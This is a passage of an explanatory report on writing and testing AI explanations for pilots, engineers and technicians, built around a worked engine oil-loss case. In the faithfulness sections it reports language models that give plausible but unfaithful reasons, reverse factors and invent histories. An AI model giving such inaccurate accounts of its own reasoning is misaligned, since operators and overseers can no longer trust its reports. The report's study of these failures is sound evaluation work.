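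A reviewer checking clarity should therefore start with a word list, then have people who haven't seen the text answer questions about it and point to where they found the answers, as the technicians did with the work cards. Asking readers whether the text is clear is a poor substitute. In the work-card study, none of the 15 rating scales showed an overall difference between the two styles of English, even though scores on the questions differed for the difficult cards. The technicians also rated one layout higher on six of the scales, but the layout had no effect on their scores on the questions.

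Drury and his colleagues found that maintenance staff usually discover language errors because someone asks for help or looks perplexed. With on-screen text, there is no such feedback unless the designer provides a way to give it, which is another reason to let readers ask for a fuller version.

### What cockpit alerts can teach

Cockpit alerts must be even shorter than STE sentences. The European and American rules, CS 25.1322 and 14 CFR 25.1322, require alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what, if anything, to do. The crew must be able to notice and understand an alert in all foreseeable conditions, including when several come at once.

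The rules also rank alerts by urgency. A warning, in red, is for conditions that need immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution, in amber or yellow, is for conditions that need immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory, in any colour except red or green, is for conditions that need awareness and may need a later response.

The FAA's guidance on the American rule recommends a fixed order for the words in a message: the general subject, the subsystem or location, then the condition, as in "ENG OIL 1 LOW". The crew always finds the same kind of information in the same place, and the message leads them to the right checklist.

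Much of this suits AI recommendations, which would also benefit from a fixed order and restraint with colour. In the oil case, the crew needs to know now but has some minutes to decide. This resembles a caution, so red would exaggerate the urgency. The rules also require an alert to disappear once its condition no longer exists. An explanation based on the 14:00 oil reading should likewise change or disappear when a later reading contradicts it.

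But alerts leave out verbs, and STE forbids that in instructions because readers may not know what action to take. Alerts can be terse because crews learn a limited set of them in training, whereas a model's reason may be new to the crew. Designers can use the clipped style for labels and values the crew already sees elsewhere, and write the recommendation and its reason in full sentences.

### How to state uncertainty

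Unlike a manual entry or an alert, a prediction needs some indication of how likely it is to be right.

Words such as "likely" are easy to read, but people interpret them differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A designer who prefers words to numbers should use very few, give each a fixed probability range, and show the range beside the word.

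Numbers also need context, because "Confidence 87%" could refer to the oil reading, the forecast or the choice of airport. The figure is also only useful if about 87% of the recommendations that carry it turn out to be right. A count of earlier cases is often better. From "External leak in 11 of 14 earlier cases", the technician can see what the system counted and how little evidence it has, which "79%" doesn't show.

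The pilot needs to see uncertainty that could change the decision. Suppose the true loss is between 1.8 and 2.2 quarts an hour, so the engine reaches its limit between 16:16 and 16:47. It would have at least 5.7 quarts on arrival at B, but at most 2.7 at the destination. Every value in that range supports the diversion, so the pilot doesn't need to see the range. If the range were 1.3 to 2.7 quarts an hour, the aircraft might reach the destination with more than 4 quarts, so the range would belong on the first screen.

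### Consistency

Partly simplified instructions can be worse than unsimplified ones. In another experiment, Drury had experienced and inexperienced participants do an easy and a difficult job on a small engine. They made the fewest errors with instructions in Simplified English, more with the original instructions, and the most with a hybrid of the two. A technician who reads a loosely worded AI text alongside an STE manual is in a somewhat similar position, though nobody in that experiment used an AI system.

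Part names cause trouble even without AI. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) points out that one manufacturer may call a part a "washer" while another calls it a "spacer", so a technician who searches for the wrong word may miss the right page. The AI text should use the terms in the manual for the aircraft being worked on. Maintenance staff in the FAA's international study also named consistent terminology as one of the main ways to prevent language errors.

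Units need the same care. Nine US quarts are about 8.5 litres, so if one display switches to litres without a label, the figure will still look plausible and readers may not notice the change.

The text can be consistent and still differ by role, because the pilot and the engineer need different facts about the same engine. Any fact they both receive should match. Showing when each reading was taken helps explain apparent mismatches. The pilot may read "9 quarts" and the technician "6 quarts", and both can be right if the first reading is from 14:00 and the second from 15:30.

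A reviewer can list every name, number, unit and time in the three texts, compare them, and recalculate each result. The reviewer can then enter the same case several times, because a language model may produce different text on each run. Small differences in phrasing are tolerable if the reasons, terms and numbers stay the same. Changing the flight number should not alter the reasons, but changing the rate of oil loss should alter the forecast and, if the change is large enough, the recommendation. A system that passes all these tests may still be wrong, for example if it always uses an outdated oil limit.

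### Actionability

Software developers face a problem like the technician's. When a run fails on GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and tests programs, the developer has to find the cause in a log that may be thousands of lines long. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models*, Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 3 explain ten such failures. Of the 811 developers they invited to rate the explanations, 31 took part.

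In 82.6% of responses, participants agreed at least partly that the explanation was clear, and in 82.7% that it clearly set out the next steps. Agreement that it met their specific needs without being too general was lower, at 74.9%. When developers described what makes an explanation valuable, 27% of their answers concerned context, such as links to documentation and the names of the conflicting components. Precise steps, specific content and brevity accounted for 18% each, and clarity for 16%. One developer found steps such as "Edit the file" unnecessary.

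These figures measure the developers' opinions. Nobody had to repair a failed build, so the study does not show whether they would have chosen the right fix. Only 4% of those invited took part, and Llama 3 is now far behind the best models. What the developers said they wanted is probably more useful to aviation than the ratings they gave.

The study's definition of actionability would need to change for aviation, because it requires steps that developers can carry out without consulting other resources, and technicians have to use the approved manual. Developers can also test a suggested fix by running the build again, whereas a captain who diverts to B cannot easily find out what would have happened if the flight had continued to its destination.

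For an aviation reader, a reason is only part of what the text should supply.

The next step should name an action and an object. "Consider the oil situation" does neither.

A deadline should be a clock time, because "in 2.5 hours" is out of date if the crew reads it ten minutes later. The system also has to calculate the latest time the crew can turn back, which may be long before the engine reaches its limit. Suppose B is directly behind the aircraft and there is no wind. Each minute flown towards the destination adds a minute to the return, so a crew that turns back *t* hours from now will land at B in 1.5 + 2*t* hours. To land within 2.5 hours, they must turn within half an hour, by 14:30, but they would then arrive exactly at the oil limit. If they turn at 14:15, they land at 16:00 with 5 quarts, so 14:15 is a more sensible deadline.

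The reference to the procedure saves the technician a search. Ha and colleagues cite earlier research in which technicians spent 20% to 40% of their time looking for information in manuals. One job on an Airbus A320 required 62 manual sections and 11 other documents. Manuals commonly number their sections in three parts, for the system, the subsystem and the unit. "See chapter 79" leaves the technician to search the whole chapter on oil, so the text should give the full task number and the revision.

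Readers also need to know what would change the advice. To reach the destination with 4 quarts left, the engine could lose no more than 5 quarts in 3.5 hours, or 1.43 quarts an hour. If the loss falls below that rate, the crew has a reason to reconsider. Stating this limit also lets pilots compare the system's reasons with their own. Outside aviation, *Human-centred explanations for artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes a trial of an interface for comparing a user's preferences with those behind a computer's recommendation. The interface's designers believe users came to see how their own preferences could affect the result.

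To check whether the text is actionable, a reviewer can give only the text to someone in the role it was written for and ask what they would do next, by when, where the procedure is, and what new fact would change their mind. A wrong or missing answer shows which part to rewrite.

### One oil loss, three texts

All names, limits and past cases in these texts are invented. The pilots see this at 14:00:

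> **Recommendation: divert to B. Decide by 14:15.**
> Engine 1 had 9 quarts of oil at 14:00 and is losing 2 quarts per hour. It will reach the 4-quart limit at 16:30.
> If you turn now, you will land at B at 15:30 with 6 quarts. You would reach the destination at 17:30, one hour after the limit.
> Review this advice if the loss is less than 1.4 quarts per hour. The oil quantity comes from one sensor.
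> Checklist: ENG OIL LOW.

The engineer gets a longer text at the same time:

> **Recommendation: send a technician, oil seals and a quantity sensor to B. Decide by 14:30.**
> Engine 1 oil quantity fell from 11 quarts at 13:00 to 9 quarts at 14:00, a loss of 2 quarts per hour. The average over the last 20 flights was 0.3 quarts per hour. Engine 2 shows no change.
> At a loss of 1.8 to 2.2 quarts per hour, the quantity will reach the 4-quart limit between 16:16 and 16:47.
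> Oil pressure is normal, but this does not rule out a leak. Of 14 earlier cases in this fleet, 11 were caused by an external leak and 3 by a faulty quantity sensor.
> Change this plan if the crew does not divert. Fault data is in manual chapter 79.

The crew turns back at once, and the technician reads this after the aircraft has landed:

> **Recommendation: look for an external oil leak on Engine 1 first. Find the cause before the next flight.**
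> Oil quantity decreased from 11 quarts at 13:00 to 6 quarts at 15:30, a loss of 2 quarts per hour.
> In 14 earlier cases in this fleet, the cause was an external leak 11 times and a faulty quantity sensor 3 times.
> Use troubleshooting task 79-xx-xx, revision 12. If you find no leak, do the sensor test in the same task.

(A real text would have the full task number in place of the x's.)

The pilots don't get the list of past causes because they can't inspect the engine in flight, and they should divert whether the cause is a leak or a sensor fault they can't rule out. The engineer needs both causes to send the right parts. The technician no longer needs the forecast because the engine is off, but needs to know where to start and which task to use.

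The numbers agree:

| Fact | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss before the recommendation | (11 − 9) ÷ 1 hour | 2 quarts per hour |
| Loss from 13:00 to landing | (11 − 6) ÷ 2.5 hours | 2 quarts per hour |
| Time to the limit | (9 − 4) ÷ 2 | 2.5 hours, at 16:30 |
| Oil at B after turning at 14:00 | 9 − 2 × 1.5 | 6 quarts |
| Oil at the destination | 9 − 2 × 3.5 | 2 quarts, below the limit |
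| Highest loss that allows the destination | (9 − 4) ÷ 3.5 | 1.43 quarts per hour |

The pilots' text rounds the last figure down to 1.4 because at a rate of 1.5 the aircraft would arrive with 3.75 quarts, below the limit. The 6 quarts at B are a forecast in the pilots' text but a measurement in the technician's, so if the gauge had read 5 on landing, the technician's text would have to use 5.

Now compare the pilots' text with a bad version:

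> Oil falling on No. 1, about 4 left in 2.5. Confidence 87%. Check alternates and consider landing soon, as this may affect the destination.

"About 4 left in 2.5" has no units, and a tired reader could take it to mean four hours of oil, so the repaired text uses quarts and a clock time. "Decreasing" replaces "falling", which could mean a leak onto the engine. "Soon" becomes 14:15, and "check alternates" becomes a named airport with an arrival time and an oil quantity. "May affect the destination" leaves out that the engine would spend the last hour of the flight below its limit. The repaired text omits the 87% because nobody can tell what it measures, and its note about the single sensor gives the crew something to compare with the oil pressure and temperature. The repaired version is about three times as long, but a busy captain can act on its first line alone.

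## How is the text generated, and does it match the system's real reasons?

A person can write texts like the three about the oil loss and check every figure. An airline can't do that for each recommendation, so software has to produce the text within seconds. The text may then give reasons that had nothing to do with the recommendation, even if it is clearly worded.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states the factors that produced the recommendation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss those factors. Operators can usually judge only plausibility. A captain who reads that the crosswind at C is too strong can look up the crosswind, but can't see whether the system used it.

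### Fixed templates filled by rules

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "Engine [number] had [quantity] quarts of oil at [time]." The system passes its recommendation and the data behind it to a set of rules, which choose the sentences, order them and fill the gaps. If the oil will reach its limit before the aircraft reaches its destination, the rules add a sentence about the destination. The same case always produces the same wording, as with the tower assistant at Alicante.

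Templates fail when a blank is filled with an old reading, or when a case matches no rule and the screen shows a vague default. They can also give a false reason, as in the earlier case where handling costs decided the diversion but the text mentioned only the wind. A rule that adds "strong crosswind" whenever the wind at a rejected airport exceeds 20 knots would produce that text. A faithful template needs rules that take the reason from the model itself.

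Matching the text to the system's real reasons is easiest when people can inspect the model's steps. In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) built such a model for jet engines. It uses sensor averages to estimate each component's health, then component damage, then damage to each spool (a shaft with its compressor and turbine), and finally remaining life. It has 411 rules that an engineer can read. The team fitted the health estimates to physical targets and froze them before training the last stage, so that training for accurate predictions couldn't change what the health figures mean. A text template could take the most damaged component directly from this model.

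### Attributions turned into sentences

Many models have no readable steps of this kind. Developers can then use feature attribution, the family of methods that includes LIME and SHAP. SHAP, the best known, gives its result in additive form:

output = baseline + sum of contributions

The baseline is the model's average prediction. In an invented example, a model predicts how many flights a fuel pump has left before it fails, and its average prediction is 120. For this pump, low outlet pressure contributes −40, high fuel temperature −25 and the pump's age +5:

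120 − 40 − 25 + 5 = 60 flights

Age adds flights because weak pumps in this fleet fail early, and those that survive tend to last.

SHAP finds these shares by averaging. If the model had only the pressure, it might predict 85 flights, 35 below the baseline. If it had only the temperature, it might predict 100, and adding the pressure would lower that by 45, to 55. The pressure's share is the average of 35 and 45, and the temperature's is the average of 20 and 30. Age adds 5 in every combination. Real models have many more inputs, so the software averages over many more combinations.

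A language model then turns the numbers into prose. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, give it a table with one row per input, showing the input's description, its value in this case, its average value and its SHAP value. The largest contributions come first. The instructions ask for at most ten sentences about the top four inputs. For the pump, the result might be:

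> Fuel pump 2 has about 60 flights left. The average prediction is 120. Low outlet pressure lowered the prediction by 40 flights, and high fuel temperature lowered it by 25. The pump's age raised it by 5.

The language model can get this wrong in several ways.

| Error | Faulty sentence | What the numbers support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | The pump's age lowered the prediction by 5. | Age raised it by 5. |
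| Order | High fuel temperature was the main factor. | Pressure counted for more. |
| Value | Low pressure lowered the prediction by 45. | It lowered it by 40. |
| Cause | Low pressure is wearing out the pump. | The model predicts fewer flights when pressure is low. |

He and Martens show a text about a student's exam prospects that contains all of the first three errors. The text gives the wrong figure for how often the student goes out, reverses the effect of weekend drinking and swaps the order of two factors.

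Sign errors, which reverse the direction of an input's influence, tend to make an explanation sound more plausible. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction 98.6% of the time, and the much smaller GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. The team calls such statements plausible falsehoods. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a similar effect with deliberately altered SHAP tables, where the errors mostly moved the text back towards common sense.

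This error is likely with the pump's age, since most people expect age to shorten a pump's life. A sentence "corrected" to match that expectation hides the surprising contribution, which may be the one the engineer most needs to see. That contribution either reflects something real about the fleet or means the prediction model has learned something wrong.

Language models also invent reasons when nothing seems to support the decision. In a third of the student cases, the three factors that contributed most to the prediction all pointed towards passing, but the decision was still remedial classes because the threshold was a 10% risk of failing. Two of the language models then described strengths as risks and told students who had never failed a class that they had had difficulties in the past. An airline that sets a low threshold for pump warnings could get explanations with the same kind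 of error.

### Why a contribution is not a physical cause

The −40 describes the prediction model, which has learned that pumps with low outlet pressure tend to fail sooner. The pressure could be low because of worn gears, a leak or a bad sensor. If someone recalibrated the sensor to give a normal reading, the prediction would rise to 105 flights, but the pump would be as worn as before.

Contributions also depend on which inputs the developer chose. Suppose the aircraft has two sensors that measure nearly the same pressure. SHAP might split the 40 flights between them, giving each −20. Fuel temperature, at −25, would then top the list even though nothing about the pump had changed.

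People who must act on a ranked list tend to look for causes in it. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe how data engineers present such a list as a transparent rationale, while decision-makers want to know what would happen if they changed something. Turning the list into a story probably strengthens the tendency to see causes, because stories link events by cause and effect. "Lowered the prediction by 40 flights" is clumsier than "shortened its life by 40 flights", but it is accurate because the list only shows what affected the prediction.

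### Checking the text claim by claim

To check faithfulness, an evaluator splits the text into claims, compares each with the model's data and calculates the percentage that the data supports. The pump text contains five claims: the prediction, the baseline and three contributions. If it gives the wrong sign for age's contribution, the data supports the other four claims and the text scores 80%.

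This score gives a small numerical error the same weight as a reversed reason. A text can also score 100% by giving no reasons at all, as "Fuel pump 2 has about 60 flights left" does. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore also measure how many of the main factors appear in the text. He and Martens count a value as correct when the text gives no number, so "high fuel temperature" can't lower the score for values. Van den Bulck and colleagues exclude such cases.

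Software can run the check and send the errors back for correction. In He and Martens's system, a language model extracts each factor's rank, sign and value from the text, a simple program compares them with the SHAP table, and a language model rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in these roles, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 in 100 to 3. A version with an extra model that gave detailed advice on the corrections left 9 unfaithful texts. When the researchers added a reviewer to make the prose smoother, the order of factors became less accurate on four of the five data sets.

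The checker makes mistakes too. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared 100 extractions with the texts by hand and found 94 fully correct. A false alarm leads only to a needless rewrite, but a missed error reaches the operator. On missed errors, both teams cite the earlier validation in *How good is my story?*, which found none, but this is thin support for using the checker in a cockpit. Even a perfect score shows only that the text matches the SHAP table, and He and Martens assume that the table matches the model.

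A stricter approach limits what the language model may write. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes reports on rotating machinery in which each number must exactly match an evidence record and each claim must be traceable to a field in that record. A separate network makes the diagnosis, so a weak language model can make the report worse without affecting the diagnosis. Developers could go further and have ordinary software insert the numbers after the language model has written the sentences.

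### Text built from manuals

SHAP doesn't show why low pressure matters physically, but manuals often explain it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software turns the case into a search, fetches matching passages from a fixed set of documents and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer that cites its sources.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) combines this with a trained classifier. The classifier ranks the possible faults, and other software finds the unusual sensor readings. The system then retrieves a description of how each fault develops and which sensors it affects. The language model DeepSeek-Chat uses all of this to write a report with a diagnosis, the physical mechanism, a comparison with the sensor evidence, reasons for ruling out other faults and maintenance advice.

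Such a report can describe the aircraft correctly without giving the classifier's real reasons. The retrieved passage explains how a blocked filter would produce these readings, but the classifier may have picked "blocked filter" because of a quirk in its training data. A careful report would state the classifier's output and the manual's explanation separately: "The classifier ranked a blocked filter first. The manual lists low pressure as a symptom of a blocked filter."

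Retrieval can fail if the search returns a passage for another engine variant or from an old revision. Even when the passage is correct, the language model can misstate it or add details that it doesn't contain. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a language model explaining film recommendations made up a viewing history when the prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, and the equivalent in maintenance would be making up a fault history.

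Evaluators can check whether a cited passage supports a sentence and, separately, whether the model used that passage to write it. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) mentions an existing tool for each check. The second check matters more to an investigator, but a technician needs the first most, because a sentence that the current manual supports is safe to follow even if the model produced it from memory.

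### When one model gives both the advice and the reasons

A language model can also take in the weather, fuel and airport data, recommend B and write the reasons itself. This needs the least engineering, but it gives an evaluator the least to check the explanation against, because there is no separate table of contributions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the explanation is unlikely to be real introspection, because it comes from the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process.

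Evaluators can still test a stated reason by changing the case. Suppose the model recommends B "because of the crosswind at C". If the evaluator removes the crosswind and the model still recommends B, the crosswind was at best part of the reason. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this idea more systematically by comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention. It finds explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

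Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for such explanations. They showed other models one of a model's answers and asked them to predict its answer to a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

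The gain is the net share of the predicting models' errors that the explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30% (0.06 ÷ 0.20). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that they reflect some self-knowledge and are not only guesses. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, leading all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

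Larger models may not solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are much better at naming a change that would reverse their own answer. Mayne and colleagues, who measure something different, find a clear benefit of size within one family of open models but no trend among commercial ones. In their tests, GPT-5.2 still produced highly misleading explanations in 7.7% of cases.

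Reasons for rejecting an option matter most to a captain who had planned to go to C, and Rastogi tested such reasons on small open models. When a model rejected an option because its description lacked some fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi added that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The effect wasn't significant in a second group, though that run may have been too small to detect it. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the supposedly missing fact was already in the description. A diversion assistant with this fault might reject C for having no fuel available when its own input listed fuel at C.

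Statements of confidence have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) shows that a model's reports about its own state can change with the wording of the situation even when the state stays the same. A statement such as "I am confident in B" therefore shouldn't replace a measured success rate.

### Explaining hard landings from flight data

*Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) applies language models to recorded flight data in a system called FlightLLM. Safety analysts and trainers would read the output when reviewing a past landing, so the paper is evidence about generating aviation text, not about advice in flight.

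The team had records from 37,929 Airbus A320 flights, including 282 hard landings, which they defined as landings with a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g. They added 422 normal landings to make a set of 704. FlightLLM uses data from the 30 seconds before touchdown. It first calculates quantities such as the time from 20 feet to touchdown and labels each on a five-step scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". CatBoost, a conventional prediction program, then classifies the landing and gives a probability. The system also retrieves the most similar normal landing and the most similar hard one. A language model receives all of this, makes its own classification and explains the result.

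The table compares the scores of three versions with those of seven other methods, as percentages. Precision is the share of predicted hard landings that really were hard, recall is the share of hard landings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlightLLM with DeepSeek | 81.6 | 85.7 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| FlightLLM with GPT-3.5 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
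| FlightLLM with GLM | 78.0 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| SDTAN (attention network) | 80.1 | 73.3 | 78.6 | 75.9 |
| CNN (convolutional network) | 77.3 | 67.1 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| IMTCN (several convolutional networks) | 66.0 | 55.9 | 67.9 | 61.3 |
| SVM (support vector machine) | 57.7 | 46.8 | 54.9 | 50.5 |
| Random forest | 56.7 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 48.7 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 56.0 | 46.0 | 60.7 | 52.3 |
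| KNN (nearest neighbours) | 54.6 | 34.6 | 16.1 | 22.0 |

FlightLLM's lead is small. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of 141 flights, which would mean it classified two more flights correctly than SDTAN. SDTAN has the higher F1 score, and the DeepSeek version misses more than a third of the hard landings. The last four methods are weak baselines because they do worse than always answering "normal", which would be right about 60% of the time. The comparison omits CatBoost on its own, so the scores don't show whether the language model improves on the CatBoost output it is given.

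The sample explanation states that the aircraft took only 2.25 seconds from 20 feet to touchdown, suggests that the pilot raised the nose too late, and says that a time above 3.5 seconds could have made the landing normal. For this one case, Xu and colleagues compared the explanation with the recorded curves and found that it fit them. They also found that all three language models gave the most weight to vertical speed, pitch and timing.

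A claim-by-claim check would still find that the sample gives 12.18 knots as the maximum wind speed, when the input is the maximum sideways component of the wind. The sample explanation is also not fully faithful, because it never mentions CatBoost's verdict, which clearly influences the answers. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.2% when the team removed that verdict. Agreement with the flight data shows that the explanation is plausible, but not that the late flare produced the classification.

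False alarms would be a bigger problem in normal use, where hard landings are rare. At the DeepSeek version's apparent error rates, the full set of flights would produce around 2,700 false alarms and 180 correctly identified hard landings. Each false alarm could come with a fluent account of what the pilot did wrong.

### Do the reasons stay the same from run to run?

An evaluator can compare the repeated runs suggested earlier for the oil texts claim by claim, counting how often the reasons, their order and the numbers agree. The evaluator can then reword the input without changing the facts and repeat the test. *From Plausible to Actionable* recommends both steps. Developers often set a language model's randomness to zero to keep its output stable, but He and Martens note that some variation can remain. Even full agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, since the crosswind rule described earlier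 gives the same false reason every time.

Repeated runs matter even more when a model carries out procedures. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how 12 language models handle emergencies in a simulated cockpit. Its 73 tasks cover two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180. The model reads instruments and sets switches while an imagined captain flies, and it succeeds only if it reaches every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule.

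The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs and the weakest in 12.3%. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4% of the tasks. Two-thirds of all failed runs achieved the most important outcomes, such as putting out a fire, but left other required steps undone. When GPT-5.6-sol left out a required step, it carried out that step in another run of the same task 88% of the time.

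The models had no handbook text or checklist to draw on, so a real assistant with access to those documents might do much better. The result is still a good argument against letting a language model supply procedures from memory.

A faithful reason can also be wrong. The Piper's handbook calls for the cowl flap, which controls the engine's cooling air, to be open during an engine fire. Three of the four models whose reasoning the team studied closed it, and their stated reason was to starve the fire of air. They acted on that reason, so it was probably the real one. Stating it could even help the crew, because a pilot who remembers the handbook can spot the mistake. Nobody can do that for a step the model skips without comment. The stronger of these four models made far fewer unexplained errors than the weaker ones, but about as many errors with a stated reason.

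Knowledge tests don't predict this behaviour well. In *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), the best model correctly answered 82.7% of 300 multiple-choice questions on aviation rules and ground operations, against about 95% in an informal quiz of professionals. Some of the questions had wrong answer keys, and the test leaves out safety-critical work. In one genuine error, which resembles the cowl-flap case, nearly all the models answered that a manual requires a safety cone at the wingtips on arrival. That is common practice, but the manual requires one under the tail. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of their models a knowledge test. Two of the six scored about the same, but one completed fewer than half as many emergency tasks as the other.

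### Templates or generated text?

Templates are predictable, so before approval reviewers can read every sentence form, test it with pilots and check the rule that selects it. Nobody can list everything a language model might write, so evaluators have to rely on samples. If they check 300 generated texts and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

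Generated text covers more cases than fixed sentence forms. It can summarise years of free-text maintenance records, answer a follow-up question that an engineer asks in their own words, and describe a combination of symptoms that nobody planned for. But developers may overestimate how much of this flexibility pilots need in the cockpit. A diversion assistant with ten possible reasons needs about ten sentence forms rather than a separate text for every combination, because the rules can list the relevant reasons in order.

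Good prose can also make errors harder to notice. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites a study of programming questions in which generated answers often contained mistakes, yet users sometimes preferred them because they were well written. The paper favours having knowledgeable staff provide the content and using language models to help with the wording.

This suggests using templates for pilots. A language model can help draft them on the ground, where people have time to correct and approve them. Engineers have more time and more varied questions, so generated text makes sense for them if software supplies the numbers and checks each claim. Technicians could get a short template with the manual reference. If a generated text fails its check, the system should show a plain template or the table of contributions. It should not keep generating new text until something passes,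 because repeated attempts give the checker more chances to miss an error.

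## How do evaluators test whether operators understand an explanation and can use it?

An explanation can match the system's real reasons exactly and still confuse the person who has to act on it. To test for this, evaluators need a definition of usability, and most use the one in ISO 9241-11 (2018), Part 11 of the international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*. It defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a specified context of use.

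Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. If a captain reads the oil-loss text and decides to divert to B but overlooks the 14:15 deadline, the reading is accurate but incomplete. Efficiency compares the result with the resources used to achieve it. For a pilot, these are mainly time and mental effort. For a technician, they also include working parts removed unnecessarily. Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

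ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. The engineer's version of the oil-loss text, for example, may be usable at a desk but not in a cockpit. A test result therefore applies only to the kind of reader, task and conditions in the test.

The standard also defines "use error", an action or omission that leads to a result the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect. ISO prefers this term to "user error" because it doesn't imply the user is to blame. ISO also notes that users may be unaware of their errors, so methods that rely on asking them can miss some.

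The main methods follow, roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

### Expert review

In an expert review, specialists read the text against a checklist. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) provide one in *Metrics for Explainable AI* and say the reviewers should be people who didn't build the system. A training captain could find a missing unit or a vague deadline in the oil-loss text within minutes. It makes sense to do this before testing with pilots, because their time is too expensive to spend on faults that anyone could have spotted. Yet *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research, found that most studies did not assess the quality of their explanations beforehand.

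The reviewer isn't flying, has plenty of time and often knows what the text is supposed to mean. A review can therefore show that a text has faults, but not that busy readers will understand it.

### Interviews and thinking aloud

Interviews can reveal misreadings that evaluators did not think to put on a checklist. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes how the German Aerospace Center developed an assistant that rates alternate airports in an emergency. In an early study, participants thought aloud as they clicked through a simple mock-up while a person secretly produced the "AI" output (the Wizard of Oz method). Later, seven airline pilots used a working version in five emergencies in an Airbus A321 simulator, then completed questionnaires and an interview.

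The seven pilots generally said they could understand the information from the AI, but some had misread the small green and red arrows as a forecast. The arrows actually showed whether a factor was important or less important to the system. A pilot who misread an arrow beside the wind at B could have expected the wind to change. Some pilots took red text to mean "out of limits", while others thought it meant only that the AI rated the value as bad. The first group might rule out an airport that the second would still consider.

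Seven interviews are too few to show how common a misreading is. The results also depend on the interviewer's skill, and transcripts take a long time to analyse. Thinking aloud doesn't work well in a realistic emergency, because pilots need to talk to each other and to air traffic control. Evaluators can instead replay a recording afterwards and ask the pilots what they understood at each point. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users to imagine when the system might give a wrong answer. This reveals more than asking "Did you understand it?", because a pilot can answer that with a simple yes.

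### Rating scales

Questionnaires turn opinions into numbers, so evaluators can compare two versions of a text. Three scales are especially relevant here.

The **System Usability Scale** (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996, has ten statements, such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently." Users answer each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring differs:

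score = 2.5 × [sum of (odd answers − 1) + sum of (5 − even answers)]

If a pilot answers 4 to every odd item and 2 to every even one, each of the ten items contributes 3 points. The total of 30 is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score of 75. About half of products score below 68, so 75 is moderately good. It does not mean that the system is 75% usable or that the pilot understood 75% of it.

HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires, notes that Brooke's original paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Later researchers have found the scale reliable. But it measures opinions of a whole system, so a pilot who likes the map may give a high score despite a confusing explanation. The statement about frequent use also poorly suits an emergency assistant, which pilots hope never to need. Evaluators can drop that statement and multiply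 the remaining points by 100/36 instead of 2.5. In the example, 27 points would still give a score of 75.

Users rate the explanation itself on the **Explanation Satisfaction Scale**, from Hoffman and colleagues. They score eight statements from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 8 to 40. The statements cover whether users understand how the system works, whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful to their goals, and whether it tells them how to use the system, how accurate it is and when to trust it. Researchers still use the scale, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

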